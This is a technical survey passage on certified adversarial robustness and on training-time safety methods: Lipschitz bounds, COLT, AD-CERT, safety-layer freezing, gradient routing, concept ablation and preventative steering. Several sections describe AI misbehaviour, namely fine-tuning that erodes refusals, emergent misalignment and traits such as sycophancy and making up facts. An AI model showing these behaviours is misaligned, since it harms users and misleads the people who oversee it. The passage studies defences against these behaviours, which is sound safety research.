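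The guarantee covers stability but not correctness. If a network misclassifies an image by a large margin, it gives every nearby image the same wrong label. The guarantee can also cover too small a range of changes to be useful, since a 1-Lipschitz network may have tiny gaps between its scores. Developers therefore train with a loss that rewards large gaps. Each layer is limited separately, but the limits become useful through training the layers together, because that loss depends on the final output.

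Standard attention layers have no such limit. They multiply information from the tokens by weights that also depend on the tokens, and such products can become steeper without bound, as x² does. Researchers have designed replacements that have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A guarantee based on a correct theorem can still be false if the program that computes it is wrong. A common way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the guaranteed distance too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as stable, although a larger share had adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance.

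### When errors add up

Limits on stretching also control how training errors build up. The bound that Belilovsky and colleagues proved on the distance between a greedily trained network and the ideal greedy solution rests on four assumptions:

- The ideal layers are 1-Lipschitz.
- Their biases (constants added to each sum) have a total length of at most B.
- When a layer receives the ideal input xⱼ, training brings its output within ε(1 + ‖xⱼ‖) of the ideal output.
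- If the trainer runs the same procedure on two slightly different sets of inputs, the resulting outputs are no further apart than the inputs were.

A representation can then grow in length by at most B per layer, so after j layers its length is at most ‖x‖ + jB. Each layer adds a new error in proportion to this length and doesn't amplify the old ones. After J layers, the total error is at most

ε [ J + J‖x‖ + B × J(J − 1)/2 ]

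With ε = 0.001, an input of length 10 and B = 1, this comes to about 0.12 for eight layers and 4.0 for eighty. Without biases, the error would grow only in proportion to depth. If each layer could stretch distances by a factor of 1.1, the first layer's error alone could grow by a factor of about 1,900 by the eightieth layer.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Two training runs on nearly identical inputs can learn the same features but place them in different units, so equally good layers can have very different activations. Even if the trained network stays close to the ideal greedy one, this doesn't show that either behaves safely.

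### Freezing the lower layers to certify the rest

A Lipschitz limit applies to every input. Other methods calculate, for each image, what a network could output if someone changed that image slightly. In *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, Balunovic and Vechev (2020) trained networks for this purpose with convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), which freezes the layers in order, starting with the first.

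COLT relies on enclosures, which are regions certain to contain every representation that the permitted changes to an image could produce. The simplest kind gives each unit a range. Suppose an input can lie between −1 and 1, and one unit copies it while another reverses its sign. Both units have a range of −1 to 1, so their sum appears to lie between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. COLT uses shapes called zonotopes, which track that both units depend on the same input and so give the correct sum. Zonotopes become inexact when a ReLU might be either on or off.

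De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, set out the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Train all the layers on adversarial examples. For each image, search for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and train on the changed image.
2. Freeze the first layer and enclose everything it could output for each image.
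3. Search inside the enclosure for the activations that raise the final loss most, and train the remaining layers on them.
4. Freeze the next layer, enclose its possible outputs and repeat.

Each stage phases in its new objective gradually. A further penalty discourages ReLU units that could be either on or off, because only these units can make the enclosure less exact. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 2, the penalty is 1 × 2 = 2, but if the range is 0.5 to 2, the unit is always on and there is no penalty.

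Because the lower layers are frozen, the upper layers learn to handle a fixed set of possibilities. If they give the right answer for every point in the enclosure, the network will give the right answer for every permitted change to the image. The search in step 3 can miss a bad point, so a separate program has to check the finished network. According to the instructions that Balunovic and Vechev published with their code, checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days.

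COLT is a form of progressive freezing in which the designer wants the later layers to compensate, because they have to tolerate any activations the frozen layers might pass on, including some that no real image could produce.

The main test allowed every colour value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by up to 2. Balunovic and Vechev reported 78.4% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. For 60.5% of the images, they proved that the network gave the correct answer under every permitted change. The best competing results at the time were 71.5% and 54.0%, respectively.

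The gain doesn't seem to depend on freezing layers. De Palma and colleagues trained all the layers together, searched for adversarial examples over a larger range of changes, and applied the ReLU penalty throughout the network. In their comparison, this method reached 78.2% accuracy and 62.0% certified accuracy, against 78.4% and 61.9% for COLT. When colours could change by up to 8, COLT did slightly better, with 28.7% certified accuracy against 27.9%. But COLT took 8.5 hours to train instead of 2.6, and was harder to use because it needed different settings at each stage.

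*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) describes another weakness of training against points inside an enclosure. If the enclosure is loose, bad points are easy to find well inside it, so learning to handle them need not tighten the enclosure. The paper's method therefore also minimises a loss based on the worst case the enclosure allows.

### Where certified training stands

The best recent methods mostly train the whole network at once, though they still calculate their bounds layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which combines two losses. One trains the network to match the predictions of a teacher network that has already learned from adversarial examples. The other passes a range for each unit up through the layers and penalises the worst final scores these ranges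 allow.

These simple ranges are looser than zonotopes, but they often work better in training. Melis and colleagues cite earlier research that explains this by arguing that tighter enclosures can make the loss harder to optimise, because it can change abruptly as the weights change.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results. The COLT row comes from the rerun by De Palma and colleagues, and the other rows come from Melis and colleagues. The AD-CERT network has seven layers, while the COLT networks had four or five, so some of the improvement may come from network size.

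| Method | Accuracy, changes up to 2 | Certified | Accuracy, changes up to 8 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 78.4% | 61.9% | 51.9% | 28.7% |
| TAPS/STAPS | 77.1% | 64.2% | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 88.7% | About 0% | 73.6% | About 0% |

TAPS and its variant STAPS divide the work in a way similar to COLT, but they don't train in stages. They split the network in two, calculate ranges for the lower part, and search for bad points in the upper part. The ranges overestimate the worst case and the search underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. SortNet, which is built from 1-Lipschitz layers, has the best certified result for the larger changes, but its result for the smaller ones is far below the best.

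Certification still greatly reduces accuracy. AD-CERT's network was 9.5 points less accurate than its teacher for the smaller changes and 19.9 points less accurate for the larger ones. The teacher kept the right answer on 72.4% of images when known attacks made the smaller changes, but the verifier could not prove that it would resist all such changes for any of the first ten images within its time limit. On TinyImageNet, with its 200 categories, AD-CERT reached only 40.1% accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy, even though colours could change by just 1.

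More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which doubling the data raised it by about 5%.

### Why harmless layers can make a harmful network

Limits on how much each layer can stretch its input combine into a limit for the whole network. This works because each layer's limit is exactly defined and a known rule combines the limits, whatever the layers learn. There is no comparable rule for behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests.

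Suppose one unit in a network outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a request is dangerous. The next layer multiplies this value by a weight, and the network refuses if the result is positive.

| Unit's output for a dangerous request | Weight | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Refused | Answered |
| +1 | −1 | Answered | Refused |
| −1 | +1 | Answered | Refused |
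| −1 | −1 | Refused | Answered |

Whether a network is safe depends on the combination of its two layers, not on either layer alone. In all four networks the unit carries the same information, and a probe could identify dangerous requests perfectly.

A designer could choose a convention in which +1 always means "dangerous" and require the next layer to give it a positive weight. Any lower and upper layers that follow this convention will form a network that refuses correctly. Concept bottleneck models are designed to establish such conventions. However, a convention can hold on the training data and fail on new inputs. Leakage also lets later layers use information beyond what the convention specifies, and skip connections let them use other information instead. A designer can check a precise condition such as "stretches no distance", but nobody has an equally precise definition of a dangerous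 request.

For these reasons, the following methods for shaping behaviour come with experimental evidence and no proof that the finished network will be safe.

### Choosing where a network learns something

Gradient isolation blocks the error signal at a fixed boundary for all data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) makes the boundary depend on the data. For each training example, the trainer chooses which units may pass back an error signal. In the simplest version, a layer's activations h become

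m × h + (1 − m) × stop[h]

where m is 1 for units that may learn from the example and 0 for the rest. The two parts always add up to h, so the network's output doesn't change. Only the units with m = 1 pass back an error signal.

A developer could use this to let texts labelled as covering a hazardous subject train only a reserved set of units, while other texts train the rest of the network. Deleting the reserved units afterwards should remove most of what the network learned about the subject. The method only prevents the labelled texts from updating the rest of the network, which can still learn about the subject from unlabelled texts.

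Cloud and colleagues found that routing could still concentrate an ability in the chosen region when they labelled only part of the relevant data. They suggest that the units in that region absorb the ability. Once these units can predict the relevant texts, unlabelled examples leave less error for other units to learn from. This resembles the consolidation that Ye and Cui saw with their flags.

Shilov and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They used it to remove knowledge of one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it gave a better balance than data filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest.

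They also tested whether the removal lasted when they trained the model further on the removed subject. The model needed seven times as many training steps to regain its former performance as one that had undergone unlearning after training. The knowledge eventually came back, so the effect outlasts the constraint but is not permanent.

### Freezing the layers that support refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. Shen Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by freezing part of the model. They compared how models process ordinary and malicious questions, and found that the two become distinguishable across a small group of neighbouring layers near the middle. To locate these layers more exactly, they scaled the weights of different groups of layers and measured how often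 the model refused.

During fine-tuning, they froze only these "safety layers" and trained the rest. Their models kept much more of their ability to refuse malicious questions than fully fine-tuned ones did, and performed about as well on the new task.

The frozen layers' activations can still change because the layers below keep learning, and the layers above can learn to respond to those activations differently. As in the example with a single unit, a signal for danger can survive while its effect on the answer changes. The experiments suggest that this didn't happen enough to remove most refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. The method offers no protection if later training updates the frozen layers.

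Unlike freezing for speed, this method may freeze layers precisely because the new data would change them.

### Removing a concept or supplying it

Two other methods change a model's activations during fine-tuning but not when the finished model is used. Both represent an unwanted concept as a unit vector v in activation space.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025) in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removes the concept by replacing each representation h with

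h − (h · v) v

The new representation has no component along v. Later layers can't use that direction, so the model has to fit the data some other way. One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

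Preventative steering does the opposite. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, first found directions for three traits, namely evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Each direction is the difference between a model's average activations when its answers show the trait and when they don't. During fine-tuning on data that would normally strengthen a trait, they added the trait's direction to the activations:

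h + αv

During fine-tuning, the trainer adds a signal for the unwanted trait, with strength set by α, which removes the model's reason to learn the trait. Suppose the training data is easiest to predict when the trait signal reaching the later layers is 2, and the original model produces 0. If the trainer adds 2, the model can fit the data while still producing 0 itself. The trainer stops adding the signal once fine-tuning is over.

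| What the trainer does during fine-tuning | Signal that the model learns to produce |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Adds 2 | 0 |
| Subtracts 2 | 4 |
| Removes the signal completely | No pressure to change from 0 |

Subtracting the trait during training would be the worst choice, because the model would learn to compensate for it and keep the stronger signal afterwards. Adding the trait lets the weights stay as they are, but one fixed addition can't suit every training example, so some pressure to learn the trait remains.

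In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, preventative steering reduced the growth of all three traits. It also preserved general ability better than fine-tuning normally and then subtracting the trait whenever the model was used.

Both methods work only if the directions capture the concept well. Concept ablation removes only one linear form of a concept, so later layers may rebuild it, as they sometimes did in the erasure experiments on BERT. Both methods intervene during training, and their benefits remain when the developer uses the model without the intervention. But training the model again on the same data without the intervention brings back the original pressure to learn the unwanted behavior.

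Goodfire names gradient routing, concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering among the inspirations for its work on guiding training. It reports that training has not yet circumvented some of the changes it makes to how gradients flow.

### Narrowing what training finds

A restriction on part of a network can be useful without guaranteeing safe behaviour. Gradient descent finds only one of the many networks that fit the training data. If a restriction makes harmful solutions harder to reach, or removes the reason for learning them, training may find a less harmful one even though the harmful ones still exist. For example, concept ablation fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment. The models could still give misaligned answers, but they gave far fewer of them.

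This benefit depends on how much training pushes against the restriction. If an unwanted feature still lowers the loss, blocking one version of it may achieve little, as in Goodfire's example of pirate slang. Training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the feature if developers supply it themselves, as in preventative steering, or confine it to a part of the network they can later delete, as in gradient routing.

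Evidence for such a benefit has to come from the behaviour of the whole network. Checking that the frozen weights are unchanged, or that a direction was absent during training, confirms only that the trainer applied the restriction. Behavioural tests give weaker assurance than a certificate. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers is below about 1%, but only for questions like those in the test. A Lipschitz certificate covers every change to an input up to a stated size, including untested changes.
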